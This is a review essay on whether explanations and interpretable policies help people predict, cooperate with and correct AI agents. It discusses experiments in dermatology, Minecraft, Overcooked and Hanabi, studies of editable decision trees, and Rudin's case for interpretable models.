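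The main weakness of the 2025 experiment is that the explanations always came second. Doctors judged the same photographs twice, at least two weeks apart, first with the plain diagnosis and then with the explanation. Chanda and colleagues cite radiology research to argue that doctors rarely remember medical images for that long. Even if that is true, the doctors could have improved with practice or paid more attention on one occasion than the other. Giving half the doctors the explanations first would have dealt with these problems.

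Part of the gain could come from doctors following the AI more often, since it was better than they were. In the cases with eye-tracking data, doctors agreed with the AI 85.5% of the time without explanations and 87.4% with them. The AI was right 86.5% of the time, so agreeing with it on about two more cases in every 100 would add about 1.4 points, or half the gain. The rest could come from better judgement, practice or chance.

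Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why only the second experiment found an effect. The AI was more accurate, the doctors saw fewer explanations at once, and they did not have to rate their confidence and trust for every image. The AI's design also differed. In 2024 it computed its diagnosis from the features it listed, but in 2025 separate parts of the network produced the diagnosis and the features, so that the AI could also learn from images without labelled features. The listed features no longer determined the diagnosis, yet this was the version with the significant gain. If the gain is real, it came from telling doctors what to look for and where, which does not require a concept-based model in the strict sense.

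### Would people notice that a model uses the wrong concepts?

Readable concepts could also help by showing that a model has learned something it should not have. The researchers who studied the Pong agent saw that it was following the opponent's paddle and knew this was a mistake. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested whether ordinary people would notice a similar problem.

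The 59 participants saw photographs of people near railway tracks, each with a simulated AI's verdict on whether the situation was dangerous. To explain each verdict, the AI displayed five other photographs that it supposedly treated as similar. For example, if all five showed someone close to the tracks, closeness had presumably influenced the verdict, but if the distances varied, it had not.

Three of the features were relevant to danger: how far the person was from the tracks, which way they were facing and what they were doing. The fourth, the background, was irrelevant. People rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job. An AI that relies on the background may fail in a new place, so people should give it a lower rating when the background stays the same in every photograph.

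| Feature | Rating when it stayed the same | Rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People gave higher ratings when the AI seemed to use the relevant features, and they gave the most weight to distance. But they did not lower their ratings when it relied on the background. Only five of the 59 people gave clearly higher ratings when the background varied, while 14 gave clearly higher ratings when it stayed the same. When the distance varied, people generally gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same, so they rated the AI more highly for using an irrelevant feature in place of the most important one. An instruction video had warned them that photographs could be too similar, which might make the AI less reliable in new situations.

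Müller and Klausing suggest that people answered an easier question: they may have judged whether each feature matters for danger rather than what the AI had learned, and ignored the background because it doesn't affect danger. A real model's bias would probably be harder to spot, because its photographs might have only sunny weather or a rural setting in common.

An earlier study by Müller, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), found that people can also be too critical. A sensible AI might group a photograph of someone walking on the tracks with photographs of people doing other things on the tracks. Participants rated such an AI as poorly as one whose photographs all showed the same wrong action. They were most sensitive to errors about a person's position relative to the tracks.

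Both studies measured how people rated the AI, so they do not show whether people would make worse decisions with it. The participants were not railway staff. Train drivers, who pay attention to details such as body language and whether someone is a worker or a child, might judge the same photographs differently. A list that names "background: test site" as a reason might also make the problem more obvious than five photographs do.

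### How many concepts can people use?

Furby and colleagues cite a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which people preferred to see at most 32 concepts, even if the model used more. The usual bird model uses 112. To keep the display manageable, Furby and colleagues put their concepts in a scrollable list, so people saw only some of them at first.

The limit of 32 concepts reflects what people prefer, and the best number for decisions could be much lower. The doctors who used the sliders changed only two or three of the 22 concepts per photograph. Chanda and colleagues think that showing every detected feature may have confused doctors in their first experiment, but too many other things changed in the second experiment to confirm this.

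Letting people choose the concepts might not solve the problem. In work by Barker and colleagues, which Furby and colleagues also cite, people's choices varied widely, and models that used them performed worse than models that used concepts selected by the model. A designer could let the model use a long list but display only the concepts that most affected the current answer. People would have less to read, but they could miss an error in a concept that isn't displayed.

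## Do explanations help when person and agent act in real time?

A doctor judging a photograph of a mole can take a minute to read a list of concepts, because the mole does not change while they read. But someone who shares a task with an agent has to stop their own work to read about the agent, which keeps moving in the meantime.

People who act alongside an agent also need an explanation to help them predict its next action, which they can't see in advance the way they can see an adviser's recommendation before deciding. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) builds on joint activity theory, which holds that good teammates share knowledge, can predict each other's actions and can redirect each other. An explanation might make an agent easier to predict, but it helps the team only if the better predictions save more time than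 the explanation takes to read.

### Watching a partner and working with one

Paleja and colleagues ran two experiments with the Minecraft helper in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*. The helper used decision trees with four leaves each. One tree predicted what the person was doing, and another used that prediction to choose the helper's next action.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions: no explanation, a status message, and the trees on screen with the active branch highlighted. Every two minutes the screen went blank and they answered multiple-choice questions about the three levels of situational awareness.

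| Level | What the questions covered | Status message | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | What the person and the helper are doing | No clear change | No clear change |
| Understanding | What the helper can do and which facts it considers | Better | Better |
| Predicting | What it will do next, or would do if conditions changed | No clear change | Better |

Viewers could already see both players' screens, which is probably why neither explanation improved perception. The trees were better for prediction because they show the conditions for each action. A message that the helper is collecting wood describes only its current action, but someone who has read the tree can work out what the helper will do once the chest is full.

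This test favoured the trees because they displayed the answers to some of the questions, and the viewers only had to watch.

In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft played the game themselves. Each built an 89-piece house alone, then three more times with the helper. They thought they were working with three different agents, but only the display changed.

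Participants' solo building times fell into two clusters, so Paleja and colleagues labelled 17 people experts and 13 novices. Novices finished faster with status messages than with trees or no explanation, and the trees did not help them. Experts took longer with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display included the helper's guesses about them as well as its own choices.

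The most informative display in the first experiment therefore did not save anyone time in the second. People still rated the helper that explained itself with trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one that explained nothing.

Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts lost more by looking at the explanation than they gained from it. They had tuned the helper with 30 pilot players to be highly cooperative, so experienced players may have found its behaviour unsurprising. The extra delay from the fuller display fits this account. But workload is not among the ratings that differed significantly between displays, so the evidence that the explanation distracted experts is indirect.

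The results for the two groups are also fragile. Paleja and colleagues divided the players after seeing the data, and 13 novices are too few to balance the six possible orders of the three displays. The published statistics for experts suggest that the test counted each person's two explained builds as separate observations, although both were compared with the same unexplained build. The shared baseline alone would give the two differences a correlation of about 0.5. Correcting for this lowers the t-value from 2.09 to about 1.7, which is not significant with 17 people.

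The researchers also wrote the helper's policy by hand, which guaranteed that the trees were small, accurate and sensible. A policy that an agent learns may not fit into a tree with only four leaves.

### Announced intentions that the policy does not keep

Fernandes and Sardinha tested explanations from a learned policy in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*. Participants played Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks carry onions to a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. The kitchen was a narrow ring around a central counter, so the cooks easily got in each other's way.

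The agent has a manager, which picks one of 12 subtasks, such as "place onion in pot", and a worker, which makes the moves. Like a concept, the subtask is a named step in the agent's computation, but it names the agent's goal rather than something the agent has detected. A message that gives the current subtask therefore accurately describes what is driving the agent at that moment.

In a pilot with eight students, constant messages were overwhelming. For the main experiment, the researchers limited messages to useful moments, such as when the person was blocking the agent or the subtask had changed, with at least six seconds between them. The 38 participants each played four 80-second games with no messages, written messages or the same messages spoken aloud.

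| | No messages | Written | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Improvement per game (points) | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Felt bond with the agent (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

People with explanations averaged 114 points, 11 fewer than people without them, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.136). By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with explanations lowering scores by as much as 25 points or raising them by up to about 4. The experiment could reliably detect only large effects, of at least 0.86 standard deviations. Detecting the observed difference, about 0.5 standard deviations, would take about 60 people in each group.

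The faster improvement with explanations was not significant either (p = 0.087). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent, but the groups with explanations also seem to have started lower. If the scores in the table are averages over the four games, a straight line fitted to the games would rise from about 118 to 132 without explanations and from about 100 to 128 with them. The messages may have distracted people at first and then become easier to use or ignore.

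The clearest result is that people felt a significantly weaker bond with the agent when its messages were spoken than when they were written or absent. Fernandes and Sardinha attribute this to how the agent makes decisions. Its manager chooses a subtask afresh at every step, ten times a second, and has no plan beyond that step. When the agent says it will serve the soup, the message is true at that moment, but the agent may choose a different subtask at the next step.

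Even a fairly steady policy can often switch to a different subtask soon after an announcement. Suppose the manager has a 98% chance of keeping the same subtask from one step to the next. The chance that it keeps the subtask for two seconds, or 20 steps, is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Over the four seconds that a written message stayed on screen, the chance falls to about 45%.

One participant with written messages noticed that, in the last two games, the agent often announced one action and then did another. Several others did not notice the text until later games, one of them not until the last. Spoken messages were harder to miss, so people who heard them may have been more aware when the agent did not do what it had announced.

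This account is plausible, but so are others. The spoken group had only ten people, and the quality of the computer voice varied with the browser. Fernandes and Sardinha's shorter conference version, with the same 38 people and the same average scores, reported no significant effect on any rating of the agent. A direct test would compare this agent with one that had to finish each subtask it announced. The second agent would be easier to predict, but slower to react when the person did something unexpected.

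This was less of a problem for the Minecraft helper because its tasks, such as gathering a resource, lasted longer. A status message can help a person plan only if it stays true long enough for them to act on it.

### Reading movements instead of messages

Partners in a shared space can also learn about each other by watching. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much messages add to this. In the study, 68 people made burgers against the clock with an agent that used the language model GPT-4o mini. In some groups the agent could send short messages about its plans, and in some the person could send requests by clicking buttons.

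Each person played three games with an agent that tried to infer their habits and three with one that did not. The table shows the average of people's best scores with each agent.

| Who could send messages | Agent without inference | Agent with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177 | 181 |
| Person only | 176 | 169 |
| Agent only | 169 | 170 |
| Both | 164 | 165 |

Teams scored highest with no messages and lowest when both the person and the agent could send them. Teams in which only the agent could send messages scored about 10 points lower than teams with none. This is not clear evidence of harm, because individual scores varied by around 20 to 25 points and each group had only 17 or 18 people. Still, nothing suggests that the messages raised scores.

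Most people who received messages said the messages were hard to follow and that they paid more attention to what the agent did. Some who read them said they avoided work the agent had already claimed. When people could send messages, most sent fewer than one per game. Inferring the person's habits did not significantly change scores, but it made people feel better understood.

A display might work better if it appears where people are already watching the agent move. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, drew an Overcooked agent's predicted next three actions as arrows on the kitchen floor. The agent was a neural network whose workings nobody could interpret. A separate model, trained on recordings of the agent's past games, made the predictions, so the arrows showed where the agent would probably go but not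 why.

The researchers divided 87 people into groups that saw no arrows, random arrows or the model's predictions. Everyone played in five kitchens with two agents. The predictions raised scores in four kitchens. Random arrows did not help, so the gain came from what the display showed. In Lai and Tan's study, by contrast, random heatmaps produced much of the benefit of real ones.

In the fifth kitchen, one player could fill the pots while the other served, and their routes hardly crossed. Most teams worked this way, so the arrows added little. The arrows were most useful when the agent had two reasonable routes and the person needed to know which one to leave clear.

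The predictions helped even though many were wrong. The model was usually less accurate with people than with the artificial partners it had been tested on, and in one kitchen it predicted only 60% of one agent's actions correctly. A wrong arrow may do little harm if the next one replaces it a fraction of a second later. People who saw the predictions also said they could anticipate the agent better, but this was a self-rating, not a test like the one in Minecraft.

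Wang and colleagues ran the game at five steps per second, so three actions covered only 0.6 seconds of play. That may be long enough to avoid a collision but not to agree on who cooks the next soup. They slowed the game to give people more time to act, so the result might not hold at the ten steps per second that Fernandes and Sardinha used.

### Predictable behaviour without an explanation

An agent may not need to explain itself if it behaves as its partner expects. The card game Hanabi is a good test of this because players must interpret each other's moves. Each player sees the other's cards but not their own, and can give only a limited number of hints about colours and numbers. The team scores up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order.

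Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had 29 people play three games with a rule-based agent and three with a reinforcement-learning agent trained to work well with unfamiliar partners. Scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but people clearly preferred the rule-based agent, trusted it more and felt they understood it better. Three people reached 24 points with the learned agent and still gave the rule-based agent the strongest possible preference.

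Experienced players judged the learned agent especially harshly. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard when their partner follows unfamiliar conventions. For example, some such agents use a colour hint to tell their partner to discard the fifth card, and a person could not guess that meaning without watching many games.

Neither agent explained anything, and players never saw the rule-based agent's rules. The experiment therefore shows that people value behaviour they can predict, but it does not test whether a readable policy or an explanation would help.

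Learned policies can also be predictable. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with 241 people, in which some learned agents had teamwork ratings among the highest and above those of the rule-based agents. Training these learned agents to base their play on the facts of the game discourages private conventions.

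The team's score was only weakly related to how people rated an agent, with a correlation of 0.20 excluding an agent that moved at random. Moves that looked irrational seemed to annoy people. Players could press a button when they found their partner's move questionable, and 43% of the presses that followed the agent playing a card were for a card already known not to fit.

Some moves that seem irrational are good because their benefit comes later. Siu and colleagues suggest either training agents to avoid such moves or explaining them to people beforehand. The second option, which their experiment did not test, would limit explanations to behaviour that people would otherwise misread.

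### How detail, speed and skill interact

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the same explanation could help one player and hinder another. Suppose that each time the agent starts a task, the person might duplicate its work or block its way, which wastes 20 seconds. An explanation makes this less likely but takes time to read.

| Player and display | Chance of a clash | Reading time | Average time lost per task |
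|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, nothing | 30% | 0 s | 6.0 s |
| Novice, status message | 10% | 1 s | 3.0 s |
| Novice, decision tree | 5% | 6 s | 7.0 s |
| Expert, nothing | 6% | 0 s | 1.2 s |
| Expert, status message | 3% | 1 s | 1.6 s |
| Expert, decision tree | 2% | 6 s | 6.4 s |

The tree prevents the most clashes for both players but also loses them the most time. The status message helps the novice but not the expert, who has few clashes left to avoid. I chose the numbers to match the pattern in Minecraft.

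 The numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not evidence for it.

Much of the tree's disadvantage comes from the time players spend reading it during the task. If a player could learn it once and use it for 20 tasks, the six seconds of reading would shrink to 0.3 seconds per task. The tree would then be the best display for both players, with average losses of 1.3 seconds for the novice and 0.7 for the expert. This would only work if the policy stayed the same and was small enough to remember. The Minecraft helper switched to a different tree in each of five phases of the building work, so its players had to keep rereading. People who study or even edit an agent's tree between games can read it when nothing else is happening.

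Speed matters because people can read explanations with little disruption when a task has idle moments. Fernandes and Sardinha cite work by Mercado and colleagues in which people operating unmanned vehicles trusted more transparent assistants more and performed better with them. In a fast game, a display has to be readable at a glance, as arrows on the floor are. But the successful arrows appeared in a slower game than the unsuccessful messages, and they also differed in content and position. No experiment reviewed here varied the pace while keeping the display the same.

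The evidence on skill is equally incomplete. Fernandes and Sardinha note that their participants were experienced gamers, with an average familiarity of 8.1 out of 10, and suggest that they had little need for status messages. But people familiar with video games may not be skilled at Overcooked, and even the Minecraft "novices" had played for at least 20 hours. Testing the idea properly would require recruiting both beginners and experts, then randomly assigning the display and the pace within each group.

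An agent can also reduce clashes by predicting what the person will do, without giving them anything to read. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) compares three versions of an Overcooked agent whose policy is a readable tree. The version that predicted its human partner's behaviour and acted on the prediction had the highest average score in all five kitchens, and most of the differences were significant. For example, if it predicted that the person would deliver a finished soup, it could start preparing onions for the next one.

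## Can people understand and correct a policy they can read?

People who study an agent's decision tree between games lose no playing time, unlike the Minecraft players. If they can also edit the tree, they can fix a poor teammate instead of working around it. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested both ideas in the game Overcooked.

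This work was a response to how rigid trained agents can be. In a ring-shaped kitchen, a person tried to reduce walking by passing ingredients across the central counter. The agent, a publicly available one trained with imitations of human players, stood still for about 80% of the rest of the game, and the team scored 0. When the person gave up the plan and walked in circles as the agent did, the team scored 40. The person had no way to tell the agent about the better plan.

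### Training a tree and cutting it down

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy's numbers in small steps that increase the reward. This is difficult with an ordinary decision tree, because a tiny change to a yes-or-no question usually changes nothing, so the training program can't tell which direction is better. Paleja and colleagues therefore start with a "soft" tree, in which each question gives a number between 0 and 1:

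y = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(w·x − b)))

Here *x* lists the features of the kitchen, *w* gives each feature a weight, *b* is a threshold and α sets how sharply the answer moves from 0 to 1. The 13 features were all yes-or-no facts about the pots, the counters and what each player was holding. To make the tree readable, the program keeps only one feature in each question and rounds the answer to yes or no whenever the agent acts. When it updates the weights, it goes back to the soft version, where small changes affect the answer.

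Each branch ends in a leaf, which gives probabilities for actions such as "get an onion". A penalty in training discourages leaves that spread the probability over many actions. Some randomness remained because trees with one fixed action per leaf did not learn as well, so even someone who knows the tree by heart can't always predict the agent's next action.

Small trees also learned poorly, so the researchers trained trees with 256 leaves and then removed the branches that no situation could reach. For example, if the top question is whether the agent is holding an onion, and the question is repeated further down the "yes" branch, the second question's "no" branch can be removed. This pruning left two leaves in the tree for one kitchen and three in the tree for the other, without changing the agent's behaviour.

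A tree with two leaves tests only one feature. Since pruning doesn't change behaviour, the original 256-leaf tree's behaviour also depended on only one of its 13 features. Such a policy is very easy to read, but it uses almost no information about the kitchen.

### Five kinds of teammate

After each game, some participants could edit the tree. They could add or remove questions, change the feature a question tested, and change a leaf's actions or their probabilities. They had no time limit, and the tree could have up to 16 leaves.

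Suppose a tree tells the agent to serve the soup if it is ready and otherwise to get an onion. A player who wants to receive onions across the counter could add a question to the second branch: if the agent is holding an onion, it puts it on the counter, and if not, it gets one. (This tree is an invented example.)

The experiment had 50 participants, with ten in each of five groups:

| Group | What people saw between games | What changed between games |
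|---|---|---|
| Editable tree | The tree | The person could edit it |
| Retrained tree | The updated tree | A program retrained it for five minutes, using the person's recent play |
| Fixed tree, visible | The tree | Nothing |
| Fixed tree, hidden | Nothing | Nothing |
| Neural network | Nothing | Nothing |

Everyone played four games in each of two kitchens. In the "forced" kitchen, a barrier separated the players, so they had to pass each other items. In the "optional" kitchen, each player could cook alone, but players could also share ingredients across the counter to make soups that mixed onions and tomatoes, which earned 50 points instead of 30.

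As a benchmark for the optional kitchen, the researchers wrote simple rules for two pairs of artificial players. The pair that worked separately scored 306, and the pair that shared ingredients scored 408.

| | Forced kitchen | Optional kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with its simulated training partner | 315 | 171 |
| Neural network with its simulated training partner | 403 | 295 |
| Scripted pair working separately | not tested | 306 |
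| Scripted pair cooperating | not tested | 408 |
| Groups that the neural-network group significantly outscored | All four tree groups | All tree groups except the editable one |
| Editable tree against fixed visible tree | No significant advantage | Editable tree significantly better |
| Groups that improved significantly over four games | None | Editable tree and retrained tree |

The evidence for editing therefore comes from the optional kitchen, where people who could edit their tree did better than people who could only read it, both in their best game and in their last one. In the forced kitchen, editing gave no significant advantage, although several people who edited their trees outscored the best player in the neural-network group in the third and fourth games.

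The neural network started with a better policy than the tree, so its lead does not show that hiding a policy is an advantage. With simulated partners, it scored 28% more than the tree in the forced kitchen and 72% more in the optional one. It had also trained with 96 artificial partners of varying skill, while the tree had trained with only one.

Comparing the visible and hidden versions of the same fixed tree is a fairer test of readability. Seeing the tree made no significant difference to scores, but with ten people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.3 standard deviations. The tree also had only one or two questions, so people had little to learn from seeing it.

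Reading the policy seems to have helped mainly when people could act on what they read. The experiment can't show that they needed a tree to do so, because no group could change the agent in another way, such as by giving it instructions in plain language. Paleja and colleagues suggest testing language as an easier way to communicate with the agent.

In the optional kitchen, no group came close to the benchmark of 408 set by two scripted players. The comparison somewhat favors the scripted players, who both followed the same plan from the first move, while a person and an agent had to arrive at one. Even so, the scripted rules are simple, and neither training nor four rounds of editing produced a team that cooperated as well.

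### Who benefits from editing?

In the optional kitchen, people who were more familiar with decision trees improved more over the four games and scored higher in the last one. Experience with video games made no significant difference. This suggests that editing favours people with technical training. But the analysis of last-game scores included all five groups, two of which never saw a tree, so familiarity with trees may partly reflect a broader skill, such as working out how a system behaves.

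Usability ratings for the editing interface also varied widely, with an average of 58 and a standard deviation of 28. Some people rated it above 75 and others below 35. Most participants were engineering students, so the general public might find it even harder to use.

### Trees, text and programs

People have to understand a policy before they can sensibly edit it, and a decision tree may not be the best way to explain one. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) showed 231 people the policy of a simulated self-driving car in one of four forms: a decision tree, a paragraph generated from the tree, a simplified and indented version of that paragraph, or a short program made of if–else statements. All four contained the same rules, so the study could test the effect of form separately from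 content, which most comparisons of explanations can't do because they change both.

Participants watched a one-minute video of the car. They then saw four short clips and predicted the car's next moves in each, choosing from five options. Afterwards they answered the same questions with the explanation in front of them.

People with the tree predicted the car's moves best. According to the researchers' statistical model, they got 1.1 to 1.3 more of the four questions right than people with either text. But people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree. Buçinca and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their food experiment.

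People's background mattered here too. The more computer science experience they had, the worse text did compared with trees and programs, in both predictions and ratings. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any such experience. One participant called the program "functionally useless" for the task.

Participants whose opening video ended with the car crashing liked the agent less than those who saw it reach a finish line, but they predicted its behaviour just as well. The same policy drove the car in both videos.

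The experiment measured people's understanding of the car but not their decisions, because nobody had to decide when to take over the steering wheel. A person might predict the car's next move correctly without realising that it was dangerous.

How well a text explanation is written also affects how much it helps. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, trained a decision tree to imitate an agent, extracted the branch that applied to the current situation and had a language model explain it. In a study with 29 people, these explanations helped participants predict an agent's next move in a simulated search-and-rescue task. They helped more than a template that put the same branch into words, and about as much as explanations by a human expert.

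Preferences were again a poor guide to which explanations helped people predict the agent's behaviour. The researchers also had a language model write explanations from samples of that behaviour, without the tree. People predicted much less accurately with these explanations but did not significantly prefer the ones based on the tree. In interviews, some participants recognised that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but liked it anyway, because it could have been true of a different agent. Participants also could not reliably spot false statements. This study, too, measured predictions and preferences, not decisions.

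### Explaining a team of agents

A person may have to supervise several agents, each with its own policy and a view of only its immediate surroundings. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarise such a team in a diagram of its tasks. Each point is a task, labelled with the agents that completed it, and an arrow means one task must come before another. If no chain of arrows connects two tasks, their order is uncertain.

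For example, suppose robot 1 puts out a fire and then helps robot 2 rescue a victim, while robot 3 clears rubble elsewhere. An arrow runs from the fire task to the rescue task, which is labeled with both robots. No arrow connects the rubble task to the other two, because robot 3 could finish before or after the other robots.

These diagrams are small enough for a supervisor to read. For nine agents with seven tasks, they had eight points, compared with 534 in a set of separate flowcharts that showed everything each agent had done over 100 runs. The comparison overstates the diagrams' advantage, because each diagram covers only one run.

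In one study, 20 people saw the diagram's contents as a table of assignments and a list of ordering rules. They answered six questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always came before another. They got an average of 4.25 right, compared with 3.1 when they used the flowcharts. They rated the table and list as more complete, but their other ratings, including how well they felt they understood the information, were not significantly better.

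A second study, with 21 people, tested answers to questions such as "Why don't these robots do this task?" The answers distinguished conditions that must hold from those that may need to hold. People predicted the robots' behaviour much better from these answers than from ones that combined separate explanations for each robot.

Both studies measured understanding, and the summaries had an advantage because they directly displayed facts the questions were about. Boggess and colleagues imagine an operator using the summaries to set priorities in a rescue, but participants did not have to make such decisions.

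### Finding out why an agent failed

To correct an agent, a person has to know what went wrong. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, explain failures with a picture of the situation in which the agent would have acted as the user expected. Their method has three steps:

1. The user says which action they expected.
2. A world model, which predicts the effects of actions, works out what would have happened next.
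3. A second model, trained on the same experience in reverse order, works backwards from that outcome to the scene that should have come before it.

The user can then compare this scene with the real one. For example, if the agent failed because someone had moved the stove, the picture might show the stove in its old place.

In the experiment, 70 people watched agents try to make coffee in a video game after the researchers had tampered with the surroundings. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and about half also saw the picture that went with each snapshot. To identify the cause of the failure, all participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess would be right one time in 16.

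| What the researchers did | Correct with pictures | Correct without pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| **All four** | **65%** | **27%** |

People with pictures took no longer and reported less mental effort. This is one of the largest effects described here, but the task suited the method. The researchers had deliberately trained each agent in a single unchanging layout, so its expected scene was likely to resemble that layout, and comparing the two pictures could almost reveal the answer. An agent trained in many different kitchens would produce a less specific expected scene.

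Singh and colleagues suggest that people could use these pictures to control an agent by changing its surroundings, for example by putting the stove back. They tested whether people could diagnose the failure, but not whether people could fix it.

People can also investigate a fault by choosing which behaviour to watch. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a tool that searches recordings of an agent for clips matching a description, such as a car that starts in lane 1 and ends in lane 4. Thirteen graduate students tried to find out what made a simulated car start aiming for other cars. Four of the eight who could search found the exact trigger, compared with one of the five who watched clips selected by a program. The groups are too small for a firm conclusion, and this study also did not test whether participants could correct the fault.

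### Concepts that teach the task

In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) studied how well people performed a task themselves after seeing an agent's explanations. They argue that a concept used to explain an agent's action should be part of human knowledge of the task, apply to many situations and relate to the agent's goal. In chess, "king safety" meets these criteria, but the position of a single knight does not. "Facing: east" in the DoorKey game would not count as a concept by this standard, although a concept-based policy can use it.

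The system learns to match moves with explanations that experts have prepared. In Connect 4, for instance, the explanation might be that a move gives control of the centre and makes three in a row. During training, the system also gives the agent extra rewards for moves that match useful concepts. The agent learned about as fast with these rewards as with ones designed by experts.

Das and colleagues report that people performed significantly better at Connect 4 and at Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, after seeing the explanations. Playing a game tests people's decisions more directly than asking them to predict an agent's next move. But the improvement does not show that people understood the agent's policy, because advice to control the centre is useful in Connect 4 whatever the agent's real reasons were. The explanations are also post-hoc, so correcting a concept in them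 would not change the agent's move.

### Deciding whether to accept a change

After someone corrects an agent, they still have to judge whether the correction helped. *Assessing Policy Updates* tested this judgement using data from 280 people who trained an agent to collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a small board. In each of five rounds, they watched the agent and marked the moves they disagreed with. The system then switched to whichever pre-trained policy best matched their corrections.

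In the control group, which received every update automatically, the new policy performed better across a range of boards in only 65% of cases. The other three groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the board where they had given feedback, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

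The choice of board mattered most when an update was harmful overall. People who saw the feedback board rejected 42% of these updates, while people who saw the board with the greatest contrast rejected 73%. The feedback board was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that board, but an agent can fix the mistake someone pointed out and become worse everywhere else.

At the end, people chose whether they or the agent would play a round for a bonus. In the high-contrast group alone, people who let the agent play had significantly better agents than people who played themselves. This suggests that the contrasts helped people judge when to rely on the agent.

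An important limitation is that the system found the board with the greatest contrast by scoring each policy with the same rule that defined good performance. A system with this rule could choose the better policy without asking anyone. Developers often ask for human feedback because they can't write such a rule. These developers would need another way to choose the board, such as looking for situations where the two policies act most differently.

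### Does better understanding lead to better corrections?

The update experiment shows that a well-chosen explanation can improve decisions about an agent, but its participants never read a policy. They compared examples of behaviour, which developers can also show for a neural network that nobody can interpret.

The link between understanding a readable policy and making good decisions remains untested. The experiments on trees, text and team summaries measured how well people could predict agents' behavior, but participants did not correct anything. Paleja and colleagues let people correct their agents but did not test how well those people understood the trees. The Minecraft experiments came closest to measuring both, and the trees improved prediction but not building times. The builders had to read while playing, however, so the result may not apply to someone who has time to study a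 policy.

A direct test would randomly assign people to see the same policy as a tree or as text, measure how well they could predict the agent's actions, and then let everyone edit the policy with the same tools. If the tree group predicted better and made better edits, that would be evidence that understanding leads to better corrections. Random assignment matters because people who already know decision trees may be better at both tasks whichever format they see. The policy would need to be good enough to be worth keeping and complicated enough that reading it takes some effort, unlike a tree with a single question.

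## Is an interpretable policy worth having?

Researchers have yet to show that people who understand a readable policy make better decisions, but there are other reasons to want one. Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Most of Rudin's examples are scores that courts, hospitals and power companies use to predict a risk. These scores give one answer per case instead of acting over time, but the same arguments apply to agents.

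### The explanation is the policy

Rudin uses "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. If a second, simpler model is used to explain the black box and matches it in every case, people could use the simpler model instead. So the two must differ somewhere. If they agree on 90% of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user doesn't know which ones. An interpretable policy avoids this problem because people read the same rule that produces the action.

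An explanation can always predict a model's output correctly and still give the wrong reason for it. For example, a model might predict rearrest for anyone with three or more past convictions. If everyone in the data from the north side of town has at least three, and nobody from the south side does, the explanation "lives on the north side" matches the model's predictions perfectly, even though the model never used addresses.

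Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. But in the data, race is correlated with age and criminal history, so COMPAS may have used only those two.

This argument is stronger against simple models that stand in for a whole black box than against explanations that cover less. For example, "The score ignores the seriousness of the current charge" is true of COMPAS, even though it leaves out nearly everything else about it. Imperfect explanations can also be useful. The pictures that Singh and colleagues generated more than doubled the share of people who could work out why the agent had failed, even though the pictures did not reproduce its policy.

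An interpretable policy can also mislead people if its inputs are mislabelled. A concept-based policy is guaranteed to act on the values in its list of concepts, but the value labelled "bone spur" may no longer match what a radiologist means by the term.

Rudin also argues that interpretable models make errors easier to find and decisions easier to challenge. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. Rudin describes an alternative with three rules, based on age and number of past crimes, that predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS does. With only two entries, about 2% of forms would contain a mistake, and a defendant could redo the calculation by hand. A judge could also see that the rules ignore the seriousness of the current crime, and take it into account separately. COMPAS ignores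 it too, but many judges may not know that.

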